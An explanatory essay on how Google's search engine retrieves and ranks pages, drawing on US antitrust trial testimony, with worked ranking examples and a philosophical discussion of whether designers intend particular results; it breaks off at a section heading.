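# Can a search engine's results be attributed to its designers' intentions, and why can't designers predict them?

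## How does a search engine decide what to return?

A web search engine takes a query, usually a few typed words, and returns a list of web pages with the most promising at the top. Google's is the most widely used. The people who build a search engine choose its purpose, decide how to measure whether it works and write much of its code, but they do not pick the pages it returns for each query. When a result is false or damaging to somebody, people ask whether the company meant it to appear and whether anyone there could have known that it would. The answers depend a good deal on how the search engine produces the list.

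Search companies keep most of the details secret. The fullest public account comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust suit over Google's dominance of search that went to trial in 2023. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search and for many years the head of its ranking team, testified on 18 October, and his morning testimony is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). He was Google's own witness, and the company wanted to show that good results depend on much more than its stock of user clicks, so his claims about the relative importance of different ingredients call for some caution. His account of the sequence of stages is more reliable, because the government's lawyer took him through it again that afternoon and hardly disputed the order, even as they argued about the importance of particular systems. Nayak also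 testified that Microsoft's Bing operates in a very similar way, though he has never worked there and could only guess at its internals.

### From trillions of pages to ten

Nayak discussed the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google does much of the work of answering it before anyone types it. Its software crawls the web, fetching pages and following their links to further pages, and stores a selection of them in an index. Nayak put the web at trillions of documents and the index at hundreds of billions. Much of what Google leaves out is spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, says that only a fraction of the pages Google crawls enter the index. Google arranges the index in tiers according to how often it expects to need a page and how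 fresh the copy has to be. A page outside the index cannot appear in the results for any query, even if it would have answered the query well.

Like the index at the back of a book, a search engine's index lists the pages on which each word occurs. Engineers call each of these lists a postings list. When a query arrives, the software may first expand or rewrite it. In 2025, Nayak demonstrated this by typing "james allan umass" into a search window and opening an internal debugging tool. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the tool showed that the software had changed "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" and added "Allen" as an alternative spelling of "Allan". The software then goes through the postings lists for the words in the query and keeps the pages that appear on all of them. For the pharmacy query, these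 would include pages containing both "medicine" and "pharmacy". A simple match can yield as many as ten million pages, as Nayak agreed under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), and the search has to finish in a fraction of a second. Google therefore sorts the lists in advance, with the likely good pages near the front, and the software stops once it has some tens of thousands.

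Matching words misses pages that answer the question in other words. Google finds some of these pages using embeddings, which are lists of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers that each place a word at a point in a space. A program computes the numbers from which words appear together in a large body of text, so that words with related meanings land close to each other. In Nayak's courtroom illustration, "porpoise" was right beside "dolphin", a little further from "SeaWorld" and far from "Paris". A system called RankEmbed does the same with whole queries and whole pages. It measures closeness with a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With invented lists of only two numbers, a query at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 with a page at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27 with a page at (0.1, 0.9), so the software would fetch the first page. Nayak testified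 that RankEmbed helped particularly with long-tail queries, which people type so rarely that Google has little or no record of how users responded to the results. In his 2025 account, RankEmbed is extremely fast and good on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. Both statements can be true if the older methods did worst on rare queries.

A quick scoring pass then cuts the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. Google applies its best and slowest scoring methods to those, and about ten make the first page. One of these methods, RankBrain, is a learned component, meaning a part of the engine whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, RankBrain rescores only the top 20 or 30 pages because running it on hundreds would take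 too much computation. A separate system, Tangram, then adds the maps, sports scores and information panels that appear alongside the web results.

The late stages can only reorder the pages that the early ones supply. Nayak said that if retrieval misses a relevant page, the effect is the same as if the page had never been in the index. But reordering can still change the results a good deal. For the pharmacy query, Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions, which was reasonable but didn't answer the question. After Google added DeepRank, a language model that takes account of how the words in a query relate to one another, the top result became a US health department page on whether a friend or relative can pick up a patient's prescription. Earlier systems had largely ignored the preposition "for", which was the key word in this query, as Nayak explained in Google's *How AI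 powers great search results*.

### What the engine measures

The software ranks pages using signals, which are numbers computed for a page, or for a page and a query together. Nayak spoke of "several hundred signals" at one point in his testimony and "maybe over a hundred" at another. The figures may differ partly because Google builds some signals out of others, so the total depends on which ones are counted. According to the notes of his 2025 call, there are more than 100 raw signals, which are basic measurements, and a smaller group of top-level signals that combine them.

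The words on the page are the most basic signal and, in Nayak's view, in some ways the most important. Google traditionally scored them in the style of BM25, a standard formula that gives a page a higher score the more often it contains the query's words. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the score is adjusted for the page's length. Links come next in his account. The clickable text of a link usually describes the page it leads to, so Google treats it as evidence of what that page is about. Google also uses the pattern of links across the web to compute PageRank, one of its original signals. Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who worked on ranking for many years, described PageRank as a distance from a known good source in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

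PageRank is one ingredient of page quality, Google's estimate of how trustworthy a page is, which stays largely the same whatever the query. Most of this estimate comes from the page itself, according to a September 2025 ruling in the same case, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Google takes clicks into account through a system called Navboost, in effect a large table that counts how often users clicked on each page for each query. Google builds the table from the last 13 months of its click log, which records what users searched for, saw and clicked. Navboost therefore has no data on a page that no user has seen yet.

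How much freshness and location matter depends on what the user wants. Nayak pointed out that a football fan wants this morning's report, but a turkey recipe from ten years ago may be better than today's. Someone who searches for pizza wants a nearby restaurant. The device can matter too. A phone user who searches for "Bank of America" may see a map of cash machines above the bank's home page, while a desktop user may see them in the reverse order. The same query can therefore return different results for different people at the same moment.

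### How the numbers become an order

The ranking function is the rule that combines the signals into one score for each page. Once every page has its score, the software sorts them. Nayak described the form of the calculation in his 2025 call. A top-level signal is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals, which is to say a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × log(s₁) + w₂ × log(s₂) + … + wₙ × log(sₙ)

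Here each *s* is a signal and each *w* is a weight, a fixed number that sets how much the signal counts. A logarithm grows by the same amount every time its input doubles, so a rise from 1 to 2 adds as much to the score as a rise from 4 to 8. As a result, a page with a very large value on one signal does not automatically outrank the rest. Google also shapes its signals so that their effect is monotonic, meaning it always runs in one direction. If more of a signal is good, raising it while everything else stays fixed never lowers a page's score.

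Kim named topicality (how well the page matches the subject of the query), quality and Navboost as the main components of the final score, so this toy example uses just three signals, for topicality, quality and clicks. Nayak gave the logarithmic form for the step from raw signals to top-level ones, and the example assumes that the final step has the same form. If every weight is 1, a page's score is the sum of the logarithms of its three signals. That sum equals the logarithm of their product, so multiplying each page's three numbers together is enough to rank the pages.

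| Page | Topicality | Quality | Clicks | Product | Score (natural log of the product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 | 3.87 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 3.69 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 3.40 |

The engine returns A, then B, then C. Page A ranks first because of its topicality and clicks, although it has the lowest quality of the three. An engineer wrote the formula and chose the weights, but nobody wrote a rule that puts A above B. The order followed from nine numbers, some of which did not exist until the query arrived, because Google computes query-dependent signals only then. The real calculation is far bigger, since a hundred signals for each of three hundred pages would make thirty thousand numbers for a single query.

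### Who checks the results

Google tests the ranking function by paying people to rate its results. About 16,000 raters around the world study a public rulebook, take a test on it and then rate what the engine returns for a sample of queries. The rulebook had 160 pages when Nayak testified, and Google (2026) told Britain's competition authority that it now has more than 180. For each query and page, a rater judges how well the page meets the need behind the query and how reliable the page is. Google combines the page ratings into a figure for each query, then combines those figures into a rater score between 0 and 100, which it calls IS, for "information satisfaction".

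According to Search Engine Land, Nayak gave 15,000 queries as an example of the sample's size. When an engineer proposes a change to the ranking, Google runs the sample through the altered engine, sends the raters any pages they have not judged before, and compares the new score with the old one. The ratings also help train several of the learned components.

Nayak found it hard to say how much difference a point makes. He testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point, presumably because other pages would fill much of the gap. He also guessed that Google had led Bing by three to four points at various times, which is six to eight times as much. The score seems more useful for comparing two versions of an engine than for judging how good either one is. According to internal documents from 2018 and 2021, raters may not understand technical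 queries and tend to undervalue recent pages. Google still uses their judgement rather than click counts as its main measure, because people click on bait. Nayak called the rulebook "our product spec". It is probably the most detailed public statement of what the designers want, which is relevant pages from reliable sources, and it includes long instructions on how to recognise them.

The raters work on samples, and no person looks at a list of results before the user does. Google's staff can act on a page in advance, for example by removing it from the index by hand after a serious breach of the rules, but the engine assembles the list itself in a fraction of a second. For many queries, nobody could have checked the list earlier either, because nobody had made the search before. New queries were 25% of the total in 2007, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2018), and Google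 has put the share at 15% since 2013. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, had expected AI to raise the share, but he says in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* that each recalculation still gives around 15%. Debbie Weinstein, a senior Google executive, gave the same figure at a marketing festival in Hamburg in May 2025 and said that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. Together, those figures imply about two billion searches a day that are new to Google.

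## What would it mean for a result to be intended?

Nobody at Google can have chosen the results for a query that nobody had typed before. Those results may still reflect someone's intentions, because the people who build a search engine can intend four different things. They can intend the engine to serve a purpose, such as helping people find relevant pages from reliable sources. They can intend it to do well on a measure of success, such as Google's rater score. They can intend a rule in the code to have a certain effect, as when an engineer boosts recent pages. And they can intend a specific page to appear, or not to appear, for a specific query.

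An intention at one of these levels can succeed while another fails. Raters tend to undervalue recent pages, so a change that raises the rater score could still make the engine worse at its purpose. An engineer's boost for recent pages could work as planned but lower the score. A change that improves the results for most of the sample queries may also put a bad page at the top for some of the others. Google may therefore have intended the engine's purpose without intending a particular page to appear.

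### General and particular intentions

A general intention concerns a kind of result, such as "return the most relevant page, whichever it is". A particular intention is that a specific page appear, or not appear, for a specific query. People can have a general intention without any of the particular intentions that would fit it.

An employer can intend to hire the best applicant without intending to hire Jones, even if Jones is the best applicant. Before she reads the applications, she may never have heard of Jones. If Jones turned out to be second best, she would hire someone else without changing her mind. Once she has read the applications and chosen Jones, she does intend to hire Jones, and she acts on that intention when she signs the offer letter. With a search engine, nobody at the company learns which page ranked first and then decides to show it. It is as if the employer had set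 up a machine to send a contract to whoever scored highest on a test.

According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains his account, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature and believes that this action has that feature. The employer wants to hire the best applicant and believes that hiring Jones would achieve this. Google's engineers want to return relevant pages and believe that their ranking function usually does. But for most queries they have no belief about which page it will return, so they have no reason, in Davidson's sense, for returning that page rather than another.

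Davidson later decided that his account did not cover intentions for the future, such as a reviewer's intention to write about a book she has not yet opened. Engineers' intentions are mostly of this kind, because they write the code long before the query arrives. But the same problem remains, because nobody can plan for a page to appear without thinking of it in some way.

### One act under several descriptions

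In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a man who is pumping water into the cistern of a house. He is also moving his arm up and down, and he may be doing many other things without knowing it. Anscombe held that these are all descriptions of one act, which can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, gives another of her examples, in which a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act.

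Davidson agreed. In his best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) recounts, someone flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and so alerts a burglar. These are four descriptions of one action, which is intentional under all of them except the last. In his own summary in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson also claims that even an unintentional action is intentional under some other description.

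An engineer who gives recent pages a boost is in the same position. By editing a file, she makes the engine favour recent pages and pushes a bakery's old page about sourdough from third place to eleventh. Anscombe's test was to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and see whether the question applies. The engineer can say why she edited the file and why she favoured recent pages. If asked why she pushed the bakery down, she would say she didn't know she had, so the question doesn't apply. Whether she acted intentionally therefore depends on which description of the act is meant.

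The idea is hard to apply to search results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who deliberately makes himself trip. He causes the trip intentionally, but the tripping happens to him and is presumably not intentional under any description. A search result is rather like the trip. The engineer's act ends when she launches her change, and the bakery's page may not drop until months later, when somebody types a query. For results, it is often clearer to ask which consequences of the launch she intended.

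### Intending, foreseeing and causing

Suppose someone has poisoned the water in Anscombe's example. If the man at the pump doesn't know about the poison, he only causes the harm to the people in the house. If he finds out and keeps pumping for his wages, he foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. His plan would not have failed if everyone in the house had stayed well, since he would still have his wages. If he is pumping in order to kill them, he intends the harm.

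Everyday language blurs this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man who pumps for his wages poisons the household *intentionally*, even though he does not *intend* to harm them. This odd-sounding usage matches how people talk, and it explains why a company can truthfully deny intending some harm and still fail to satisfy its critics.

The engineer who boosts recent pages intends them to rise. If she is competent, she also foresees that some excellent old pages will fall. She causes the bakery's loss without intending or foreseeing it, unless she has looked at that query. Foresight, too, can be general or particular. A road planner can be sure that people will die on a new motorway without being able to name any of them, and everyone who works on ranking knows that some of tomorrow's results will be bad. Blame may depend on whether a designer could have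 foreseen a particular bad result or only that there would be some.

### What a company can intend

So far, this section has treated the designer as one person, but thousands of people work on Google's search engine. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can have its own aims and beliefs, which need not match those of its members. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. For example, three managers might have to decide whether to launch a change to the ranking. Company policy is to launch a change if it makes results more relevant, runs fast enough and treats small sites fairly.

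| | More relevant? | Fast enough? | Fair to small sites? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the policy |

Each of the three managers thinks the change fails a different condition, so all three oppose the launch. But a majority thinks each condition is met, so if the company decides by voting on the conditions, it launches the change. The intention to launch then belongs to the company, even though none of the managers started out with it.

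A search company's purpose may work similarly. An engineer who works on making retrieval faster may never think about whether medical pages are reliable, yet her work serves a company that aims to show reliable pages, as the raters' rulebook shows. Sceptics reply that talk of a company's intentions is shorthand for what its members agree to go along with. The three managers, after all, know the policy and accept the outcome.

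Even if List and Pettit are right, a company probably doesn't have a particular intention about each result, because nobody has considered whether an ordinary result should appear for its query. One could argue that the ranking function is itself one of the company's decision procedures, like the vote, and so Google decides on every result it returns. But the vote combined the judgements of managers who had considered the change, and for an ordinary search result there are no such judgements to combine.

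### Five results, from chosen to deplored

A search company's intentions about particular results are clearest when its staff remove a result by hand. In Europe, people can ask a search company to remove results that appear when someone searches for their name. By May 2024, Google had reported more than 1.5 million such requests since 2014, covering over six million web addresses, according to *Once Upon a Time, "About 1.170 Results"* (Korenhof, 2024). When Google's staff grant a request, they decide that a particular page should not appear for a particular name. Their intention covers only part of the list. If the removed page was third, the fourth page moves up, and the person who granted the request may not have considered that page.

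The helpline box, which Google shows when a query suggests that the user may be thinking about suicide, is a less straightforward case. Hyung-Jin Kim, the ranking engineer, said that "tons of work" went into its curves and thresholds, according to notes of his 2025 call published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Roughly, a curve turns a measurement into a strength, and the box appears when that strength reaches the threshold. The designers know exactly what the box contains but could not list all the queries that will bring it up, so they intend a specific result for a general kind of query. If somebody types a desperate sentence that no engineer has ever seen and the box appears, it seems right to say that Google intended it to, because the engineers had this kind of situation in mind. The box might also appear for someone looking up a song with "suicide" in the title. A lower threshold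 reaches more people in danger but also produces more of these false alarms, which the engineers can foresee but do not want.

Engineers aim other rules at a class of sites. Kim said that he started Google's page quality team 17 years before the call, around the time content farms were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. Suppose that engineers write a rule to demote such sites. They probably have some notorious farms in mind and check that those fall, so they have particular intentions about them. They have only a general intention about a farm they have never heard of. A good site that resembles a farm may fall too, and the engineers may have foreseen a few such cases. All three owners see the same drop in their site's ranking. The price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s after Google changed its algorithm in June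 2006, as Phillips-Brown (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality*, and the size of such a drop cannot show what the engineers were aiming at.

When a new query returns an ordinary result, the designers had only the general intention, and none of them intended that particular result. If the page is good, people may still say that the engine worked as intended. They are right in the sense that the result fits the designers' general intention, just as the employer gets the sort of person she hoped for.

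Some results appal the people who built the engine. In 2011 Safiya Noble, who studies information and technology, searched for "black girls" while looking for things to do with her teenage nieces. The top results were all highly sexualised pages, as Munton (2022) describes in *Answering machines*. This could happen without anyone intending it. Whether it went against the designers' intentions depends on whether we consider the engine's overall purpose or a particular rule. The results plainly failed the purpose of helping people like Noble find what they need. But if a rule favoured whatever most people clicked after typing those words, the rule may have worked exactly as its author planned. If someone then complains, and staff look at the results and leave them in place, they can no longer say that they didn't know about these pages for this query.

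### When is a result a mistake?

The philosopher Jessie Munton argues that a search engine can return a wrong result by a standard that doesn't depend on what the user wanted. That standard doesn't depend on what the designers wanted either, so a result could be wrong even if they had chosen it deliberately, although calling it a mistake suggests that somebody tried to do something and failed.

Some errors are obvious, such as the wrong height for the comedian Stephen Colbert. A list of pages is harder to judge because it isn't true or false. Munton suggests treating a search as a question. Someone who types "how to cook eggs" is in effect asking where to find information about cooking eggs. The engine then has to identify the question and point to pages that answer it. A page is relevant if it narrows down the possible answers. If the question is what's for tea, "fish fingers" rules out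 spaghetti, while a remark about the novel someone is reading rules out nothing. For a vague query such as "devilled eggs", a good list covers several likely questions, including how to make them and where the dish comes from.

Munton gives good reasons why user satisfaction, though a simpler standard, cannot be the only one. Someone who types "vehicle registration" hoping to read about how the senses register the world can hardly blame the engine for returning pages about cars. We could ask what would satisfy a reasonable user instead, but we would need another standard to decide who is reasonable. Going by the majority is also a problem, because the people whose searches produced Noble's results were probably far fewer than the black women and girls those results described. In 2016 Google changed its autocomplete, which suggests endings for a query as someone types, to remove antisemitic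 suggestions about Jews. The change must have frustrated some users, but it need not have made the engine worse.

This account is weakest when it has to identify the question. As Munton recognizes, if we work out the question from the results, any list will answer it perfectly. She therefore judges an engine's interpretation of a query partly by how much information it keeps easy to find. She compares engines to city transport systems, which are worse, other things being equal, if they neglect whole districts. But the first page has room for about ten results, so any choice neglects something, and someone has to decide which neglected information matters. Munton accepts that standards of knowledge alone cannot settle that. A critic could say that in hard cases "the engine got it wrong" means little more than "I would have put other pages first". That objection is fair when the choice is close,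 but it is a weak defence of the results Noble saw, because every page at the top answered the same narrow question, which is a failure on almost any view of what matters.

Phillips-Brown judges a search engine by its aim, which is relevance. Every search engine has this aim, whatever else its owner wants from it, just as every copier has the aim of copying, even one designed not to copy banknotes. An earlier version of the paper distinguished systems that serve other values from systems that fail on their own terms, as a search engine would if it returned irrelevant pages by accident. The current version concentrates on the other values, which can *override* or *supplement* relevance. They override it when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the European Commission accused Google of doing for its own shopping service. They supplement it when they settle an order that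 relevance leaves open.

Relevance has several dimensions, so it can fail to determine which of two pages should rank higher. Phillips-Brown imagines two pages for the query "hurricane". One explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses the obscure Hurricane Hortense, and the other is a short page about Hurricane Katrina. Suppose, with invented scores, that the detailed page gets 8 for information and 2 for the prominence of its subject, and the short page gets 3 and 6. With equal weights, the detailed page wins by 10 to 9. If prominence counts double, the short page wins by 15 to 12. The user's purpose sometimes determines which weights are right, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no such purpose. Phillips-Brown concludes that no search engine can rank by relevance alone.

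If that is right, designers influence results in ways they may not intend. When a search engine gives prominence a lot of weight, pages about a little-known political party rank lower, even if nobody at the company has a political aim. The engineer intended the weighting and may have foreseen that pages on obscure subjects would rank lower, but probably neither intended nor foresaw the effect on this party. Phillips-Brown thinks the party still has grounds for complaint, because the company could just as well have chosen other weights.

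The best objection to the argument that neutral search is impossible is that relevance may always settle the order. Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr and his colleagues, deny that having many dimensions makes things impossible to compare. If they are right, either one hurricane page is more relevant than the other or the two are exactly tied, and the argument loses its main premise. An engineer would still have to choose weights without knowing which ones were correct. It would also still be hard to tell from a single odd result whether the engine had misjudged relevance or some other value had affected the order.

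Paulan Korenhof goes further than either of them in separating search results from what anyone meant. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur observed that a written text can take on a meaning its author did not give it. Korenhof applies this to search engines and concludes that their power over what they present "may bypass human intentions on multiple levels". Someone who gives an interview about an illness, for example, is talking to readers who are interested in the illness. A search for her name instead presents the illness as a fact about her. This may help explain why people have asked Google to remove harmless articles, including reports of football fans raising money for children in need.

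But most of the intentions that fail in these examples belong to authors, users and the people whom the pages mention. The company largely achieves what it intended, which was to index pages without asking each author first and to pick out the passage that best matches the query. Korenhof also stresses how much control the operators keep, while an author who dislikes a result can do little except change the page or block the engine from indexing it. In one of Korenhof's examples, the designers' intentions presumably fail too. Because Google counts links in a page's favour, people who link to a site to warn others about it can push it up the results, which is the opposite of what they wanted.

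## Which parts of the ranking do engineers write, and which are learned from data?

An engineer who writes a rule favouring recent pages knows what she wants the rule to do, even if she can't predict which pages it will move. With a learned component, she chooses the data and a target, and a program finds the numbers that bring the component's output closest to that target. If Google produces more of its ranking this way, less of the ranking will consist of rules that anybody had in mind.

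### A decade of ranking by hand

For about ten years after Pandu Nayak joined Google in 2004, its search team made little use of machine learning. Nayak testified in the US District Court for the District of Columbia that the team held a "deeply philosophical position" that it had to understand its systems in detail, so its engineers wrote the ranking functions by hand (*Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). When something went wrong, as he said it "reliably" did, an engineer who understood the function could find the part that had caused the failure and fix it.

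The engineers did let programs set some of the numbers inside these functions. For example, an engineer might decide that freshness should count and have a program calculate how much from data. Nayak still considered such systems understandable, presumably because anyone on the team could read the function and see what each number did.

In 2015, Google began to use machine learning much more. Some of the groundwork came from Google Brain, a project that the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng and the Google engineer Jeff Dean had started by 2011. They trained neural networks too large for any single computer. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and training determines the numbers used in them. There are far too many of these numbers for anyone to understand one by one.

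### What RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed compute

RankBrain, which Google launched in 2015, scores how relevant a page is to a query, even if nobody has typed that query before. Suppose the data show that a certain page is relevant to "cheap flats in Rome". The query "cheap apartments in Rome" differs by one synonym, so the two queries have similar embeddings, and RankBrain will tend to give the page a high score for both. Nayak could not remember any single launch that had improved search more. But RankBrain ignored word order, so it treated "dog bites man" much the same as "man bites dog".

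DeepRank takes account of word order. It uses BERT, a language model that Google's researchers published in 2018, which computes a different embedding for the same word depending on the words around it. In Nayak's example, "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", the embedding for "it" is close to the one for "animal". If the sentence ends with "too wide" instead of "tired", the embedding for "it" is close to the one for "road". The engineers did not have to write a rule about pronouns to get this behaviour, or a rule about prepositions to get a better answer to the pharmacy query.

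RankEmbed, which fetches pages at an earlier stage, is a dual encoder, according to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call that the U.S. Department of Justice published. It converts queries and pages into embeddings separately, so Google can compute the pages' embeddings in advance. This probably explains much of RankEmbed's speed.

Google trains RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed on its click logs and on scores from its raters. RankBrain uses a few months of logs, DeepRank a little more than half as much, and RankEmbed a small percentage of what DeepRank uses. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), by the government's expert, includes a table of training data adapted from one by Google's expert, Edward Fox. In Oard's table, the final stage of training for both RankBrain and DeepRank is on rater scores. The table also has an entry for Navboost, which is itself a table of clicks.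 Google's engineers wrote the functions for Navboost, but those functions contain numbers that a program sets by trying to maximise the rater score.

Fox tested how much these components depend on the large volume of clicks they learn from. When Google retrained six of them with less user data, the rater score changed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing on the same measure was 3.9 points. Oard objected that Google had left many other components unchanged, and that the effect on long-tail queries was substantial. Many individual results could also change without changing the average score, if the gains and losses cancelled out.

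Google has since added larger models. MUM, which it announced in 2021, has a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers set during training) as BERT, and Google used it in about 90 launches in one year. One launch improved the suicide helpline box. Engineers set the thresholds for that box, but a learned classifier estimates whether a query comes from someone in crisis. Google trained the classifier on a small set of example queries, without any click data, and the new version doubled the box's coverage in seven languages.

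### Choosing an objective instead of a rule

When a program fits a learned component, it adjusts the component to maximize or minimize a quantity called the training objective. In pairwise learning to rank, a common method, the program learns from pairs of pages where somebody has preferred one to the other. The following example shows one step of this method, with invented numbers and a standard textbook objective that may not be the one Google uses.

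Suppose a page's score is *w₁* × match + *w₂* × links, where "match" measures how well the page's words fit the query and "links" measures how many other pages point to it. Both weights start at 1. Page P has a match of 2 and a links value of 1, so it scores 3. Page Q has a match of 1 and a links value of 3, so it scores 4 and ranks first. A rater prefers P.

The objective is to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

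loss = ln(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here *s₁* is the score of the preferred page and *s₂* is the score of the other. The loss is close to zero when *s₁* is much higher than *s₂*, and it grows as *s₁* falls relative to *s₂*. Currently *s₁* − *s₂* is −1, so the loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31.

The program now changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Calculus gives the size of the correction as 1/(1 + exp(s₁ − s₂)), which is 0.73 here and would be close to zero if P were already far ahead. The program multiplies this by a step size, which an engineer has set at 0.5, and by the difference between the two pages on each signal:

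w₁ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.73 × (2 − 1) ≈ 1.37

w₂ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.73 × (1 − 3) ≈ 0.27

| Page | Match | Links | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (the rater's choice) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| R (another query) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| S (another query) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.4 |

P is now ahead of Q, and the loss has fallen to about 0.36. The engineer chose the objective, the starting weights and the step size, and decided to learn from raters. Neither she nor the rater chose 0.27; the rater only said which page was better. R and S, the results for a different query that no rater has looked at, have also changed places. Real training repeats this step over a huge number of pairs, so the final weights depend on all of those judgements together.

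With two weights, the engineer can see that links now count for less, and she can restore the old weight if she decides the change was a mistake. In a neural network, the same kind of step adjusts an enormous number of parameters, and few of them have a meaning as plain as "how much links count".

Her choice of data can matter more than any weight she might have written herself. If she takes the pair from the click log instead, and users mostly clicked on Q, the same calculation gives weights of about 0.87 and 1.27, and Q stays first with a bigger lead. Nayak said in 2025 that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because people can easily manipulate them.

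Learning from raters lets the designers' general intentions influence the engine, because Google writes the rulebook, the raters apply it, and a program fits the model to their judgements. But the ratings may not fully capture those intentions. Oard quoted a 2018 document warning that raters cannot accurately judge how popular anything is, and a 2021 one calling the rater score "an approximation of user utility". He also accused Google of "teaching to the test", since it trains its components on rater scores and then uses rater scores to measure how good its results are. He argued that this favours Google in comparisons with Bing, which does not train on those scores. It also weakens Google's own checks, because if raters consistently overlook something and a model learns to overlook it too, the rater score is unlikely to reveal the fault.

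### What "hand-crafted" means at Google

Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim said in February 2025 that engineers hand-craft almost every ranking signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, according to notes of his call that the U.S. Department of Justice published. To make a signal, he said, they look at the data, choose a function such as a sigmoid, and work out where its threshold should be.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns a measurement *x* into a strength between 0 and 1:

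strength = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The strength reaches one half at the midpoint *m*, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *m* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, a measurement of 6 gives 0.12, 10 gives 0.50 and 14 gives 0.88. Kim said that in the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint by hand. For most signals, though, Google uses a statistical method called regression to find the curve that best fits data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels.

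So a program set some of the numbers in most of the signals Kim calls hand-crafted. These signals differ from DeepRank in that an engineer chose the shape of the curve, knows what each number does and can change one without disturbing the rest. Kim's list of exceptions also looks too short. In his own call two weeks earlier, Nayak described RankEmbed as one of Google's main signals trained with language models, and the name of what seems to be another, earlier learned system is blacked out in the published notes of that call.

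Kim said Google keeps signals of this kind because it knows what to fix if anything breaks, the same reason Nayak gave for the early years. Engineers can also change how a signal handles unusual cases, for instance after bad publicity. Developing these signals is slow. Topicality, which combines the links to a page, the words on it and how long users stayed there, was under constant development until about five years before the call.

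Kim thought that Microsoft builds very complex systems with machine learning and then finds it hard to know where to look when something needs fixing. He thought deep learning had made this worse and called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing. Kim works for Google, so he is not the best witness on how Microsoft builds Bing. His contrast also fits poorly with Nayak's testimony about how similar the two engines are, although Nayak was explaining why they are easy to compare and may not have had this difference in mind.

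### "A modicum of control"

Google's engineers have admitted that their learned components are hard to understand. In March 2016 Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, answered questions at a search marketing conference. According to the headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016), he said that Google doesn't fully understand RankBrain. The reporter was in the audience, but he summarised the remark instead of quoting it and wrote that Haahr was joking "on some level", so the article is weak evidence for a claim that people in the search business like to repeat. Nayak's testimony is better evidence, because he said under oath that deep learning systems are "much harder to understand" than the older ones.

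Nayak was answering the judge, Amit Mehta, who had asked how the models work together. He said that Google wants to use the models because they are powerful, but does not turn the whole ranking over to them. Google keeps "a modicum of control" by adding their outputs as signals to a ranking function that its engineers still understand, where other signals, such as page quality, balance them.

Engineers can set how much a learned model counts toward the ranking, but they have much less control over which pages it scores highly. Suppose the older signals give page A a score of 3.0 and page B a score of 2.5, and a learned model then adds 0.2 to A and 0.9 to B. B ranks first, with 3.4 to A's 3.2. An engineer can see from these scores that the model put B ahead, but not why it scored B higher. If she halves the weight on the model's output, A ranks first, with 3.10 to B's 2.95. But this also reduces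 the model's effect on every other query, including those where it was right.

Nayak's answer also omits his testimony from earlier that morning that RankEmbed retrieves pages as well as helping to score them. If RankEmbed alone fetches a page, that page appears in the results only because of a learned component, and the ranking function can do no more than move it down. The ranking function is also partly learned. According to Oard's table, Google uses rater data to train the step that integrates some of the signals into the ranking.

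Google has tried to make DeepRank easier to understand. According to Nayak's 2025 account, it found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results. Kim mentioned a system called eDeepRank that is meant to separate the output in this way to make the model's signals more transparent, but he knew little about the details. If it works well, engineers could adjust one part of the model's output without weakening the rest.

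### How far X has gone

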